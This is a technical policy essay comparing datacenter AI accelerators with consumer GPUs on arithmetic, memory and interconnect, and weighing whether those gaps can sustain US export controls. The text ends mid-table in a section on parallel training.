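# Memory Bandwidth and Interconnect as Barriers Between Datacenter and Consumer AI Hardware

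## The hardware gap and the argument built on it

Modern AI models run on chips that multiply and add large grids of numbers very fast. Makers build the strongest of these chips, called accelerators, for datacenters and sell them in servers and racks. NVIDIA, the American company behind the H100, the B200 and the new Rubin accelerators, also sells gaming cards, the graphics cards that go into home computers. Slides that NVIDIA (2025) showed at the Hot Chips engineering conference describe the gaming version of its Blackwell generation as the "same architecture" as the datacenter version, tuned for graphics. The two versions differ in what surrounds the arithmetic units: how much memory a chip has, how fast it can reach that memory, and how it connects to other chips.

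Governments care about the difference between datacenter and gaming chips because chips are one of the few ingredients of AI that they can stop at a border. The United States restricts the export of datacenter accelerators to China and treats gaming cards far more leniently. IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a think-tank report from before the release of GPT-5, put the price of a high-end gaming card at less than a tenth of a datacenter chip's, and its theoretical performance per dollar at three to six times as high. If training required only arithmetic, a buyer who couldn't get accelerators could use gaming cards instead and spend less. Four properties of a chip determine why this doesn't work now and how long that will remain true.

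### Four quantities

Arithmetic throughput is the number of calculations a chip can do in a second. It is measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), usually in trillions (teraFLOP/s) or thousands of trillions (petaFLOP/s). A throughput figure means little without its precision, the number of bits used for each value. A chip usually does about twice as many calculations per second at 8 bits (FP8) as at 16 bits (FP16), and more again at 4 bits (FP4), but the values are coarser. The figure also depends on whether the maker quotes a dense rate, which counts only calculations the chip actually does, or a sparse rate, which assumes the chip can skip zeros placed in the model in a fixed pattern. Quoting the sparse rate often doubles the advertised figure, but large training runs seldom use this kind of sparsity.

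Comparing speeds quoted at different precisions can reverse a ranking. NVIDIA's H100, an accelerator from 2022, is 4.7 times as fast as the company's top gaming card, the RTX 5090, at dense 16-bit work, but the advertised figures make the gaming card look about 70% faster. NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* page lists 3,352 "AI TOPS" (trillions of operations per second), while its H100 page lists 1,979 teraFLOP/s. Both figures are sparse, but the first is for 4-bit values and the second is for 16-bit values. NVIDIA's technical description of the gaming chip gives 209.5 teraFLOP/s for dense 16-bit work with running totals kept at 32 bits, the arrangement NVIDIA has offered for training since its Volta chips. The H100's dense figure is half its sparse one, as Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100* page notes, or about 989 teraFLOP/s.

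Memory capacity is how much data the memory attached to a chip can hold, in gigabytes. That memory has to hold a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and during training it also has to hold working values. Memory bandwidth is how fast data moves between the chip and that memory, in gigabytes per second. More capacity does not always come with more bandwidth. By NVIDIA's specification, DGX Spark, a small desktop computer for AI work, has 128 GB of memory, four times as much as the RTX 5090 gaming card's 32 GB, but it moves data at 273 GB/s, compared with the RTX 5090's 1,792 GB/s. At those speeds, reading through its entire memory takes the RTX 5090 about 18 thousandths of a second and DGX Spark nearly half a second.

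A chip that can process data faster than memory supplies it spends part of its time idle. William Wulf and Sally McKee named this problem the "memory wall" in 1994 because processors were improving much faster than memory, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026). How much the memory wall slows a workload depends on its arithmetic intensity, the number of calculations it does per byte fetched.

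The fourth quantity is interconnect, the links among chips. Developers train large models on thousands or tens of thousands of chips, which have to exchange results throughout the run. When the links are slow, chips sit idle until those results arrive, much as a single chip sits idle when its memory is slow to supply data.

### Types of memory and link

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is fast because it sits right beside the processor. The manufacturer stacks several memory dies (thin pieces of silicon circuitry), links them with vertical connections called through-silicon vias, and mounts the stack on a silicon base shared with the processor. The short distance allows many more parallel wires than a circuit board does. On NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra accelerator, eight stacks supply up to 8,000 GB/s, or about 1,000 GB/s each. According to AI Frontiers, HBM makes up half the production cost of an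 AI chip. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron account for 97% of the wafers.

Gaming cards use GDDR, separate memory chips that sit on the circuit board around the processor. GDDR has fewer wires than HBM and runs each one very fast. The RTX 5090 has 512 data lines at 28 gigabits per second each, for a total of 1,792 GB/s, which is less than two HBM stacks deliver.

LPDDR, the low-power memory used in phones and laptops, offers a lot of capacity at low cost and low power, but it transfers data more slowly. PC Gamer's *Thanks to the Computex, we now know that there's an RTX 5070-like processor inside it* reports that the chip in DGX Spark has as many processing cores as the RTX 5070, a mid-range gaming card. Its memory bandwidth is well under half the card's, at 273 GB/s compared with 672 GB/s.

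Links come in two tiers. A scale-up link joins the chips in one server or rack so tightly that software can treat them almost as a single large chip. NVIDIA's scale-up link, NVLink, runs at 900 GB/s on the H100, which is the sum of 450 GB/s in each direction, according to Lockwood's hardware notes. NVLink connects 72 chips in NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72 rack.

A cluster network connects those servers and racks to one another over InfiniBand (a network standard from supercomputing) or Ethernet. Each chip in the GB300 rack gets 800 gigabits per second (100 GB/s) of network bandwidth each way, or 200 GB/s in both directions combined, which is a ninth of its NVLink bandwidth.

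The RTX 5090 has no NVLink and no network port. It connects to the rest of the computer through PCI Express, the general-purpose slot on the motherboard, at about 128 GB/s in both directions combined.

### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference

AI developers use these chips for three workloads that strain them differently. In pretraining, a new model learns to predict text or other data from an enormous collection of examples. The chips process large batches in parallel, calculate how each parameter should change, and combine their results before the next step. Most of the argument about hardware barriers concerns pretraining, because a conventional run requires all of its chips to keep exchanging results from start to finish.

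Inference means running a trained model. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and for every token the chip has to read the parameters involved from memory again. With few users at once, the chip does little arithmetic per byte read, so memory bandwidth tends to limit the speed.

Reinforcement learning, which developers apply after pretraining, combines inference and training. The model first makes many attempts at a task, which is inference, and a program or another model scores them. The developer's software then trains the model by adjusting its parameters to favour the better attempts. Hardware that is impractical for pretraining may therefore still be useful for reinforcement learning, and anyone making a claim about "training" needs to specify whether they mean pretraining, reinforcement learning or both.

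### The chips compared

The per-chip figures below come from NVIDIA's specification pages. Those for the B200 are one-eighth of the totals that NVIDIA (2026) and NVIDIA publish for eight-chip servers. Arithmetic rates are for dense operations, and link speeds are the sum of both directions.

| Chip or device | 16-bit arithmetic, teraFLOP/s | 4-bit arithmetic, teraFLOP/s | Memory capacity and type | Memory bandwidth, GB/s | Scale-up link, GB/s | Cluster network, GB/s |
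|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGX Spark (desktop) | not stated | about 500 | 128 GB LPDDR5x | 273 | none | 50 |
| RTX 5090 (gaming card) | 209.5 | 1,676 | 32 GB GDDR7 | 1,792 | none (PCI Express: 128) | none |
| H100 (2022) | 989 | no 4-bit mode | 80 GB HBM3 | 3,350 | 900 | 100 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 9,000 | 180 GB HBM3e | 8,000 | 1,800 | 100 |
| Rubin | 4,000 | 35,000 | 288 GB HBM4 | 19,200 | 3,000 | 450 |
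| **Rubin ÷ RTX 5090** | **19** | **21** | **9** | **11** | **23** (against PCI Express) | no counterpart |

NVIDIA's DGX Spark datasheet (2025) lists one petaFLOP/s at 4 bits, with a footnote that this assumes sparsity. The entry of about 500 teraFLOP/s is the dense rate, inferred from the RTX 5070, which has the same number of cores and a dense rate of 494. The H100's network figure assumes NDR InfiniBand at 400 gigabits per second for each chip. NVIDIA also sells the B300, an upgraded B200 with the same memory bandwidth. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300* page lists 268 GB of usable memory, 13,500 teraFLOP/s at 4 bits and twice the B200's network speed.

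NVIDIA's pages give different figures for Rubin. The table uses those from the page for the 72-chip Vera Rubin rack, which is now in production. The page for eight-chip servers still lists preliminary values of 22,000 GB/s for memory and 3,600 GB/s for NVLink, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* reported the same memory figure in January 2026. With those values, the last row would show 12 for memory bandwidth, and 23 would become 28.

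Ordinary laptops and phones fall below the first row because they use the same family of memory as DGX Spark over fewer lines. DGX Spark moves about 8.5 gigabits per second on each of its 256 lines. At that speed, a laptop with the common 128 lines would reach roughly 137 GB/s, and a flagship phone with 64 lines roughly 68 GB/s. These are estimates from line counts, and individual products vary. Their neural processors, small blocks of circuitry for running trained models, do not fit the arithmetic columns because makers rate them in 8-bit integer operations. Microsoft requires at least 40 trillion of these operations per second in laptops that carry its Copilot+ label, while the RTX 5090 performs 838 trillion.

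The last row of the table shows that the RTX 5090 trails Rubin by more in arithmetic than in memory capacity or bandwidth, and at 8 bits the arithmetic gap widens to a factor of 42. The older H100 gives the same ordering, with 4.7 times the card's 16-bit arithmetic, 2.5 times its memory capacity and 1.9 times its memory bandwidth. The gap in links is larger. The H100's NVLink is seven times as fast as the card's PCI Express slot, and the difference is much greater between computers. A machine with a 10-gigabit Ethernet port moves 2.5 GB/s counting both directions, 1/180 of what a Rubin chip gets from its cluster network. The case for memory as a lasting barrier therefore has to rest on how much memory training needs and how slowly the memory gap closes, rather than on the gap's current size.

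### How export controls measure a chip

US regulators express arithmetic throughput as total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its dense rate in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers, using whichever supported precision gives the highest result. For the H100 at 16 bits, that is 989.4 × 16, or about 15,830. The result is the same at 8 bits, because the rate doubles and the bit length halves. The RTX 5090 has a TPP of 6,704 and Rubin has 140,000, both at 4 bits.

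The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces US chip export controls, which require a licence to ship chips above set performance limits to China and certain other countries. Since December 2024, the controls have also covered HBM sold separately. High-end gaming cards are covered too, but can qualify for an exception because they are not "designed or marketed for use in data centers".

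### Three senses of "durable"

People may mean different things when they call the hardware gap durable, and those differences matter for how long a control that relies on the gap would work.

Some barriers last because they come from physics. Light in glass fibre takes about five milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres. Adding more fibres lets the link carry more data but does not shorten the delay, so chips in two distant cities will never exchange results as quickly as chips in one rack. Engineers can only arrange the work so that the delay matters less.

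The hardware gap can last because of cost. No physical limit keeps HBM out of home computers. According to AI Frontiers, the first product to use it was AMD's 2015 Fiji chip, which went mainly into gaming cards. HBM then moved to the datacenter, where buyers pay far more per chip. The gap will last as long as HBM stays too expensive for consumer hardware, which could be decades, though a single glut in the memory market could end it sooner.

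The seller may also maintain the hardware gap by choice, in which case a single product launch can remove it. A company that sells an accelerator for ten times the price of a gaming card has a reason to keep the card from doing the accelerator's job. IAPS reports that NVIDIA has artificially limited the AI performance of some gaming cards, and that the licence for its gaming-card drivers (the software that operates the card) forbids most datacenter use. IAPS also warns that this incentive could reverse. If gaming cards became the only product that NVIDIA could legally sell to Chinese AI companies, it would have a reason to make them better at AI.

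All of these may contribute to a given gap, and a regulator who mistakes a seller's choice for a physical limit will expect too much of the gap.

### The argument in five premises

The technical claim in the affirmative case, made in premises 1 to 3, is that large-scale training will stay tied to datacenter memory and interconnects. The policy claim, made in premises 4 and 5, is that governments can use this dependence, and that limits on memory and interconnects would stay useful to them for longer than limits on arithmetic. A reader could accept the technical claim and reject the policy claim.

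1. **Large-scale training needs memory and links as well as arithmetic.** A chip with plenty of FLOP/s but too little memory, or too slow a connection to its neighbours, would waste much of its arithmetic on a large run. The premise concerns degree. Every chip needs some memory and some link, and the dispute is over how much a run loses when it has less than an accelerator provides.

2. **Consumer devices will not acquire these parts or make up for them by numbers.** This is really two predictions. One is about products: gaming cards, laptops and phones will go on without HBM and fast scale-up links, or will get them so late that accelerators have moved far ahead. The other is about quantity: a buyer with a very large number of weaker devices still could not match a cluster of accelerators. IAPS gives both sides something to work with. It estimated that datacenter chips would be about three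 times faster than gaming cards at training large models in 2025 and about five times faster in 2035, yet it also judged that a determined buyer could assemble enough gaming cards to develop significant AI capabilities.

3. **Software will not remove the need.** Researchers have developed low-communication training, a family of methods in which groups of chips work alone for many steps and exchange updates only now and then. Others shrink the data that a chip has to store. The premise allows that such methods work. It denies that they work well enough, at the scale of the largest models, to let a developer do without the hardware.

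4. **The parts can be specified and controlled.** A regulator has to write a definition that catches the hardware it is after, spares ordinary electronics, and survives contact with engineers whose job is to design a product just beneath the limit. HBM has an advantage here, since its makers produce it separately and a later packaging step joins it to the processor, so it can be the subject of a rule in its own right. For whole chips IAPS was pessimistic. It knew of no technical classification sturdy enough to replace the distinction between datacenter and gaming products, and advised BIS to keep that distinction for the time being.

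5. **Limits on memory and links are overtaken later than limits on arithmetic.** Any fixed limit ages. Consumer products improve until they cross it, and the regulator then has to raise the limit or start controlling toys and laptops. This premise says only that the crossing comes later for memory and links, which could be true even if premise 2 fails in the end. NVIDIA's top gaming cards suggest why someone might believe it. Between the RTX 3090 of 2020 and the RTX 5090 of 2025, TPP almost tripled, while memory bandwidth rose by about 90% and memory capacity by a third. But the starting distances pull the other way. To match Rubin, the RTX 5090 would need 21 times its present TPP and only nine times its present memory, so the answer depends on where a regulator draws each line as well as on how fast the products move.

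## Memory: how much data a chip must hold and move

Memory can limit a large training run, as premise 1 claims, by being too slow or too small. When a gaming card is used for pretraining, its memory problems come almost entirely from too little capacity.

### The roofline model

Take a chip with peak throughput P, in FLOP/s, and memory bandwidth B, in bytes per second. If a workload does I calculations for each byte fetched (its arithmetic intensity), the memory can supply data for at most B × I calculations per second. The chip cannot exceed P either, so

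attainable throughput = min(P, B × I).

Engineers call this the roofline model because a graph of throughput against intensity climbs in a straight line and then goes flat. It flattens at I = P/B, the chip's peak throughput divided by its memory bandwidth. Faster memory doesn't increase throughput above that intensity, but it does below it, where arithmetic units sit idle until data arrives.

Language models spend most of their arithmetic multiplying tokens by large grids of parameters called weight matrices. Suppose that each token is a list of d numbers and the matrix has d rows and d columns. Each of the d² weights takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a batch of b tokens costs 2bd² calculations. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per value, the chip reads 2d² bytes of weights and 2bd bytes of tokens, and writes 2bd bytes of results. The intensity is

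I = 2bd² / (2d² + 4bd) = b / (1 + 2b/d).

When b is much smaller than d, the intensity is roughly b, because the chip uses each weight it fetches for all b tokens. With d = 8,192, the intensity is 1 for one token, 241 for 256 tokens, and about 2,700 for 8,192 tokens. *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, a 2024 analysis by the research institute Epoch AI, reaches the same result for two square matrices. The arithmetic grows with d³ and the memory traffic only with d², so the traffic becomes negligible once the matrices have more than about 10 million entries in total.

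The formula assumes that the chip fetches each value once. In practice, a whole matrix may not fit in the processor's fast on-chip storage, so software works through it in blocks and fetches some values more than once. At 16 bits, a t-by-t block of results has an intensity of about t/2, so 600-by-600 blocks are enough for any chip in the table below. Each block takes up a megabyte or two, and the RTX 5090 has about 98 MB of shared on-chip cache.

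### Where each chip stops waiting for data

Dividing dense 16-bit throughput by memory bandwidth gives the intensity at which each chip reaches its corner.

| Chip | 16-bit arithmetic, teraFLOP/s | Memory bandwidth, GB/s | Calculations per byte at the corner | GB/s per teraFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | 71 | 936 | 76 | 13.1 |
| RTX 4090 | 165 | 1,008 | 164 | 6.1 |
| RTX 5090 | 209.5 | 1,792 | 117 | 8.6 |
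| H100 | 989 | 3,350 | 295 | 3.4 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 8,000 | 281 | 3.6 |
| Rubin | 4,000 | 19,200 | 208 | 4.8 |

The RTX 5090 has 2.5 times as much memory bandwidth per unit of arithmetic as the H100, so memory bandwidth isn't what holds it back in training. The card keeps an advantage even when it stores running totals at 16 bits instead of 32, which doubles its 16-bit rate. It then needs 234 operations per byte of memory traffic to keep its processor busy, still fewer than the H100 needs.

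Pretraining batches are far larger than any of these corners require. According to Epoch AI, the Falcon-180B pretraining run used 4 million tokens per step on 4,096 GPUs arranged as 64 copies of the model, so each copy processed about 62,500 tokens per step. Even if the developer split those into 30 portions, each would contain about 2,000 tokens.

AI Frontiers argues that AI chips often sit idle waiting for data and that HBM has become effectively mandatory for high-performance accelerators. Accelerators need HBM because they can do so many calculations per second. With the RTX 5090's memory, an H100 would have to do 552 calculations per byte moved to reach its peak speed, and a Rubin chip more than 2,200. The RTX 5090 itself can use GDDR because it does fewer calculations per second and so needs less data. The claim about idle chips fits text generation much better than the matrix multiplications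 of pretraining.

Bandwidth can become a bottleneck again in very large clusters. According to Epoch AI, the total arithmetic in an efficiently planned run grows with the square of the model's parameter count, while the arithmetic in each layer for one batch grows only roughly in proportion to the parameter count. To finish a bigger run in the same time, a developer has to split each multiplication into smaller pieces across more chips, and a piece that is thin in any one dimension does little arithmetic for each byte moved. Epoch AI estimated that memory and network traffic together would start to dominate a three-month run at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The largest model known at the time had used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

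A developer using gaming cards would have to cut each multiplication into even smaller pieces, because it takes 4.7 cards to match one H100's arithmetic. If the extra cuts were spread evenly over the multiplication's three dimensions, intensity would fall by a factor of 1.7 and the card would keep its advantage, but if they were all made along the thinnest dimension, intensity would fall by a factor of 4.7 and the card would lose that advantage.

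### How many chips hold a training run

A chip stores much more than the model itself during pretraining. *Dive into Big Model Training* (2022) counts 16 bytes for each parameter in a common arrangement that mixes 16-bit and 32-bit values:

- 2 bytes for the weight itself, at 16 bits
- 2 bytes for its gradient, which tells the software how to change the weight
- 4 bytes for a more exact 32-bit copy of the weight
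- 8 bytes for two running averages, one of recent gradients and one of their squares

Adam, the usual optimizer (the procedure that turns gradients into updates), needs the running averages. These averages and the 32-bit copy make up the 12 bytes of optimizer state.

A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs 1.12 terabytes, and a model of that size is no longer large. One of DeepSeek's open models has 1.7 trillion parameters, according to the software developer Willison (2026) in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, and would need 27.2 terabytes by the same calculation.

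| Chip | Memory, GB | Chips to hold 70 billion parameters | Chips to hold 1.7 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 32 | 35 | 850 |
| H100 | 80 | 14 | 340 |
| B300 | about 263 | 5 | 104 |

The B300 row uses the 2.1 terabytes that NVIDIA lists for a server of eight chips, or about 260 GB per chip. NVIDIA also advertises 288 GB per chip, and with that much memory, four chips would be just enough to hold the 70-billion-parameter model. Supermicro's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture Solutions* (2025), a server maker's datasheet, labels the 288 GB as physical memory, which probably explains the difference.

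Memory bandwidth does slow pretraining a little during the optimizer update. At the end of each step, the chip reads and writes about 28 bytes per parameter and does very little arithmetic with them. On an RTX 5090 this takes as long as training on about 550 tokens, and on an H100 about 1,400. That time is small compared with the rest of a step that covers tens of thousands of tokens per copy of the model.

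The counts in the table don't include activations, the intermediate results that a chip saves during the forward pass through the model and uses in the backward pass to compute gradients. Their size depends on the model's design and on how much text the chip processes at once. By a rough estimate, a 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192 needs 22 MB per token. A 4,096-token passage would therefore take about 91 GB, more than an H100 holds.

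### Getting by with less memory

In the simplest form of parallel training, data parallelism, every chip keeps its own copy of all 16 bytes per parameter and works on different text. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues removed this duplication in *ZeRO* (2019) by sharding, or making each chip responsible for only a share of the stored values. They trained models with over 100 billion parameters on 400 GPUs this way.

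ZeRO has three stages, and the stage a developer needs depends on how much memory the chip has. For a 70-billion-parameter model on 64 chips, stage 1 shards the optimizer state and leaves 293 GB on each chip. Stage 2 also shards the gradients, which leaves 155 GB. Stage 3 shards the weights as well, which leaves 17.5 GB. A B300 has enough memory for stage 2, but an H100 or an RTX 5090 has to use stage 3 or split the model in some other way.

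*Scaling Large Language Model Training on Frontier with Low-Bandwidth Partitioning* (2025) reports that stage 1, which shards the optimizer state, moves the same amount of data as ordinary data parallelism. *Rethinking Memory and Communication Cost for Efficient Large Language Model Training* (2023) explains that in stage 3, each GPU has to collect the weights it lacks from the others before both the forward and the backward computation, and discards them afterward. For the 70-billion-parameter model, each GPU therefore brings in nearly 140 GB twice. Counting the gradients, it moves about one and a half times as much data as under plain data parallelism. Saving memory this way puts more load on the links between chips, where the gaming card is weakest.

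Recomputation reduces the memory needed for activations. The chip saves only the input to each layer and recalculates the other activations when it needs them. In the example above, this cuts 91 GB to about 5 GB plus the working values of one layer, but it requires a second forward pass. A forward pass takes about two calculations per parameter per token and a backward pass about four, so the total rises from six to eight, or by a third.

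With full sharding and recomputation, 64 RTX 5090 gaming cards could hold the 70-billion-parameter run. Each card would need about 26 GB for its shard, the activations of one 4,096-token passage and the layer in progress. Recomputation would increase the arithmetic by a third, and sharding would require heavy traffic between the cards.

Offloading moves data out of the chip's own memory into the computer's main memory or onto its solid-state drives. *Dive into Big Model Training* describes ZeRO-Infinity, a later version of ZeRO that uses both. The data then has to come through the PCI Express slot, which on an RTX 5090 carries about 64 GB/s in each direction. Replacing memory bandwidth with the slot's bandwidth in the roofline model moves the card's corner from 117 to about 3,300 calculations per byte, so the card can stay busy if it handles at least 3,300 tokens each time a weight passes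 through the slot. With recomputation, the activations for that many tokens fit in the card's memory.

In principle, one gaming card with 1.1 terabytes of memory and storage behind it could train a 70-billion-parameter model at full speed, but training would take about 119 years. That figure includes the extra third of arithmetic for recomputation and assumes no pauses and 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio from the widely used Chinchilla scaling law. Real offloading is slower, because drives often can't supply data as fast as the slot can carry it, and the main processor may have to update the parameters itself. A developer who accepts offloading needs extra chips mainly for their arithmetic. Keeping all the data in fast memory instead would require 35 cards before training could start.

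Lower precision shrinks the stored values themselves. Keeping Adam's two running averages at 16 bits instead of 32 saves four bytes per parameter, which brings the 70-billion-parameter model down to 840 GB, or 27 gaming cards. However, lower precision can lose small updates to rounding. A weight in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, has only two to three significant decimal digits, so an update of a thousandth of its value would disappear. The usual arrangement therefore keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, and a developer who shrinks that copy needs another way to preserve small updates.

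### One token at a time

Text generation for a single user is at the opposite end of the roofline. The chip processes one token at a time, so it does only two calculations with each weight it reads. Storing weights at 4 bits reduces the number of bytes it must read. Epoch AI uses an average of 0.54 bytes per parameter for such models. At that average, a model with 30 billion parameters takes up 16.2 GB, so a device's maximum speed in tokens per second is its memory bandwidth in GB/s divided by 16.2.

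| Device | Memory bandwidth, GB/s | Limit for a 30-billion-parameter model, tokens/s | Limit with 3 billion parameters active, tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship phone (estimate) | 68 | 4 | 42 |
| Ordinary laptop (estimate) | 137 | 8 | 85 |
| DGX Spark | 273 | 17 | 169 |
| RTX 5090 | 1,792 | 111 | 1,100 |
| H100 | 3,350 | 207 | 2,100 |
| B300 | 8,000 | 494 | 4,900 |

These numbers are upper limits, and other delays matter more as the numbers grow. Few phones have enough memory to hold the model. The limits also assume that the chip generates one token each time it reads the weights. A small helper model can guess several tokens ahead for the large model to check in a single pass, which raises the limit when the guesses are good.

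At 111 tokens per second, the RTX 5090 uses about 3% of its arithmetic capacity. The H100 uses just over 1%. Because arithmetic doesn't limit either chip here, the RTX 5090 reaches more than half the H100's speed with only about a fifth of the H100's arithmetic capacity.

With batching, a chip generates text for many users at once. Each reading of the weights serves all of them, so total output rises until arithmetic becomes the limit. Not counting the memory each conversation needs, the RTX 5090 reaches this limit at about 32 users and 3,500 tokens per second in total, and the H100 at about 80 users and 16,500 tokens per second. The H100's lead in total output therefore grows to match its full lead in arithmetic speed.

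In practice, the gaming card may run out of memory first. A model stores intermediate values for every earlier token in a conversation, known as the KV cache, to avoid recomputing them. Epoch AI assumes about 7.1 GB of cache for an 8,000-token conversation, plus about 2 GB for software overhead. With the 30-billion-parameter model loaded, an RTX 5090 then has room for one such conversation, an H100 for eight and a B300 for 34. Each user's cache also adds to the data read per token, which lowers the RTX 5090's single-user limit from 111 to 77 tokens per second. Techniques for shrinking the cache ease all of these limits, but the chip with more memory can still serve more people at once.

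NVIDIA, citing SemiAnalysis tests from April 2026, gives a cost of about $0.09 per million tokens for the open model GPT-OSS-120B on H100s, at 66 tokens per second for each user. At that speed, one user generates about 240,000 tokens an hour, which cost about two cents. A provider can sell at such a price only by serving many users on the same hardware.

Mixture-of-experts models help a single user most. They divide many of their parameters into groups called experts and send each token to only a few of them. A 30-billion-parameter model that activates 3 billion parameters per token still has to fit in memory, but the chip reads only a tenth of it for each token, which explains the last column of the table. Batching reduces this gain because different tokens use different experts, so the chip ends up reading most of the model. Such a model needs a batch roughly ten times as large to reach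 the same intensity as a dense model. During training, every parameter takes up 16 bytes of memory, whether or not a given token uses it.

Mixture-of-experts models especially benefit devices with a lot of slow memory. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 comes in a version that uses all of its 27 billion parameters for every token and a mixture-of-experts version that uses 10 billion of its 122 billion. The two score the same in *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026), a comparison by the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. At 4 bits, DGX Spark could generate at most 19 tokens per second with the smaller model and 51 with the larger one. The larger model, at 66 GB, does not fit on an RTX 5090, which could run the smaller one at up to 123 tokens per second.

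### How far consumer hardware trails the frontier

In August 2025, Epoch AI compared the best open models that fit on a single top gaming card with the strongest models of any kind. It set the upper limit at 28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the RTX 5090, and fitted a trend to each group of models. The gaming-card models trailed by 6.3 to 7.4 months on two question-answering tests and one combined index, and by 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. Epoch AI cautioned that developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. It also assumed conversations of 8,000 tokens when setting the size limits, although some reasoning models wrote answers averaging 20,000 tokens.

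More recent results point to a similar lag. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis reported Intelligence Index scores of 42 for Qwen3.5 27B, matching GPT-5 at medium reasoning, and 39 for Google's Gemma 4 31B, matching GPT-5 at low reasoning. OpenAI had released GPT-5 eight months earlier, but these were not its strongest settings, and the best models had reached 57 by then.

By August 2026, Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index, which Willison noted was one point below open models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters. This suggests that, on this index, a model small enough for a gaming card scored almost as high as open models dozens of times its size. The comparison doesn't measure the lag behind the leading closed models. Subtracting 52 from April's 57 wouldn't measure it either, because Artificial Analysis revises the index.

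A model that people can run at home cannot be better than the best open model, so home models lag behind closed ones by at least as much as open models do. Epoch AI put the average gap between open and closed models at four months in May 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong that analyzed 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Most of the evidence for gaming cards comes from public tests, so the true lag is probably closer to a year than to six months.

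The evidence for phones is thinner. Tunguz, a venture investor, reports that a phone-sized version of Gemma 4 matched GPT-4o after 23 months, based on a single coding test. Artificial Analysis' broader *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* ranks K2 Horizon 7B slightly above Gemma 4 31B on a newer index. At 4 bits per parameter, K2 Horizon 7B takes up just under 4 GB, and a flagship phone could run it at up to 18 tokens per second.

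Small models still fall well short on factual knowledge. On Artificial Analysis's test of knowledge and hallucination (stating false things as fact), Qwen3.5 27B scored −42 and Gemma 4 31B scored −45, compared with −10 for GPT-5. The 397-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 scored −30. Artificial Analysis attributes the pattern to size and says more reasoning cannot close the gap. If that is right, memory capacity limits how much factual knowledge a model on a consumer device can store, even when the device is fast enough to run it.

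Training these models takes far more memory than running them. Qwen 3.8 27B takes up about 15 GB at 4 bits, less than half of an RTX 5090's memory. Training it at 16 bytes per parameter would take 432 GB, or 14 cards, before counting activations. Epoch AI also attributes part of the small models' progress to distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, and someone has to train the larger one first.

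## Links: how a training run is divided among chips

A single H100 running at 40% of its peak speed would take about 47 years to train a 70-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens. Developers therefore divide a run among hundreds or thousands of chips, and every way of dividing it makes chips wait for one another's results. According to premise 1, slow links would make that wait long enough to leave much of the chips' arithmetic capacity unused. The length of the wait depends on how the run is divided, because one method can send nearly 300 times as much data as another for the same model.

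Chips send and receive at the same time when they exchange results, so the link's one-way speed determines how long the exchange takes. That speed is 450 GB/s for the H100's NVLink and 50 GB/s for a 400 Gb/s network card.

### Four ways to divide the work

In data parallelism, where every node has its own copy of the model, the nodes add up their gradients before any weights change and share the total, so that each copy makes the same update. Engineers call this operation an all-reduce. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, derive the least traffic it can involve. Among D nodes, D − 1 messages have to pass before any node can know the full sum of one gradient value, and another D − 1 have to carry that sum to the rest. For a model with N parameters, each node therefore receives

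2N(D − 1)/D ≈ 2N values per step.

Nodes combine their gradients once per step, and the amount of data they exchange doesn't depend on how many tokens each node has processed. Network switches that add up the gradients in transit can roughly halve that amount.

Tensor parallelism splits the weight matrices inside each layer. Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, describe the arrangement in NVIDIA's Megatron software. Where a layer multiplies by two matrices in a row, the software cuts the first by columns and the second by rows, so each chip can work through both without contacting the others. Each chip then has only part of every sum, and an all-reduce combines the parts. A layer needs two all-reduces in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. With T chips, L layers of width d and a batch of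 b tokens, each chip receives

8bLd(T − 1)/T values per step.

This volume grows with the batch, unlike the traffic in data parallelism, so processing more tokens at once doesn't reduce the amount of data exchanged per token.

Pipeline parallelism assigns consecutive layers to different chips, like stations on an assembly line. Each chip passes its output to the next, and gradients return the same way in the backward pass. With P stages, the total is

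2bd(P − 1) values per step.

Pipelines send little data, but they leave chips idle while the pipeline fills and empties. To keep this "bubble" small, developers split each batch into m microbatches and send them through one after another. Narayanan and colleagues give the idle time for P stages as (P − 1)/m of the useful computing time, which is 22% for eight stages and 32 microbatches. If each chip handles v separate groups of layers instead of one, the bubble shrinks by a factor of v, but traffic grows by the same factor. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph describe a newer schedule that removes the bubble by postponing part of the backward calculation, but it needs about twice the memory.

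Expert parallelism, used for mixture-of-experts models, places different experts on different chips. At every layer, each token's values travel to the chips that hold its chosen experts, and the results travel back. The backward pass repeats both trips. If each token uses k experts, and all of them are on other chips, the total is

4kbdL values per step.

The table gives the time per token, in millionths of a second, for the last three methods on H100s. The model has 80 layers, a width of 8,192 and 16-bit values. The tensor and pipeline rows assume 70 billion parameters divided among eight chips. The expert row assumes a larger model that activates 70 billion parameters and eight experts per token.

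| Method | Data each chip receives per token | Arithmetic at peak speed | Exchange over NVLink | Exchange over a 400 Gb/s card |
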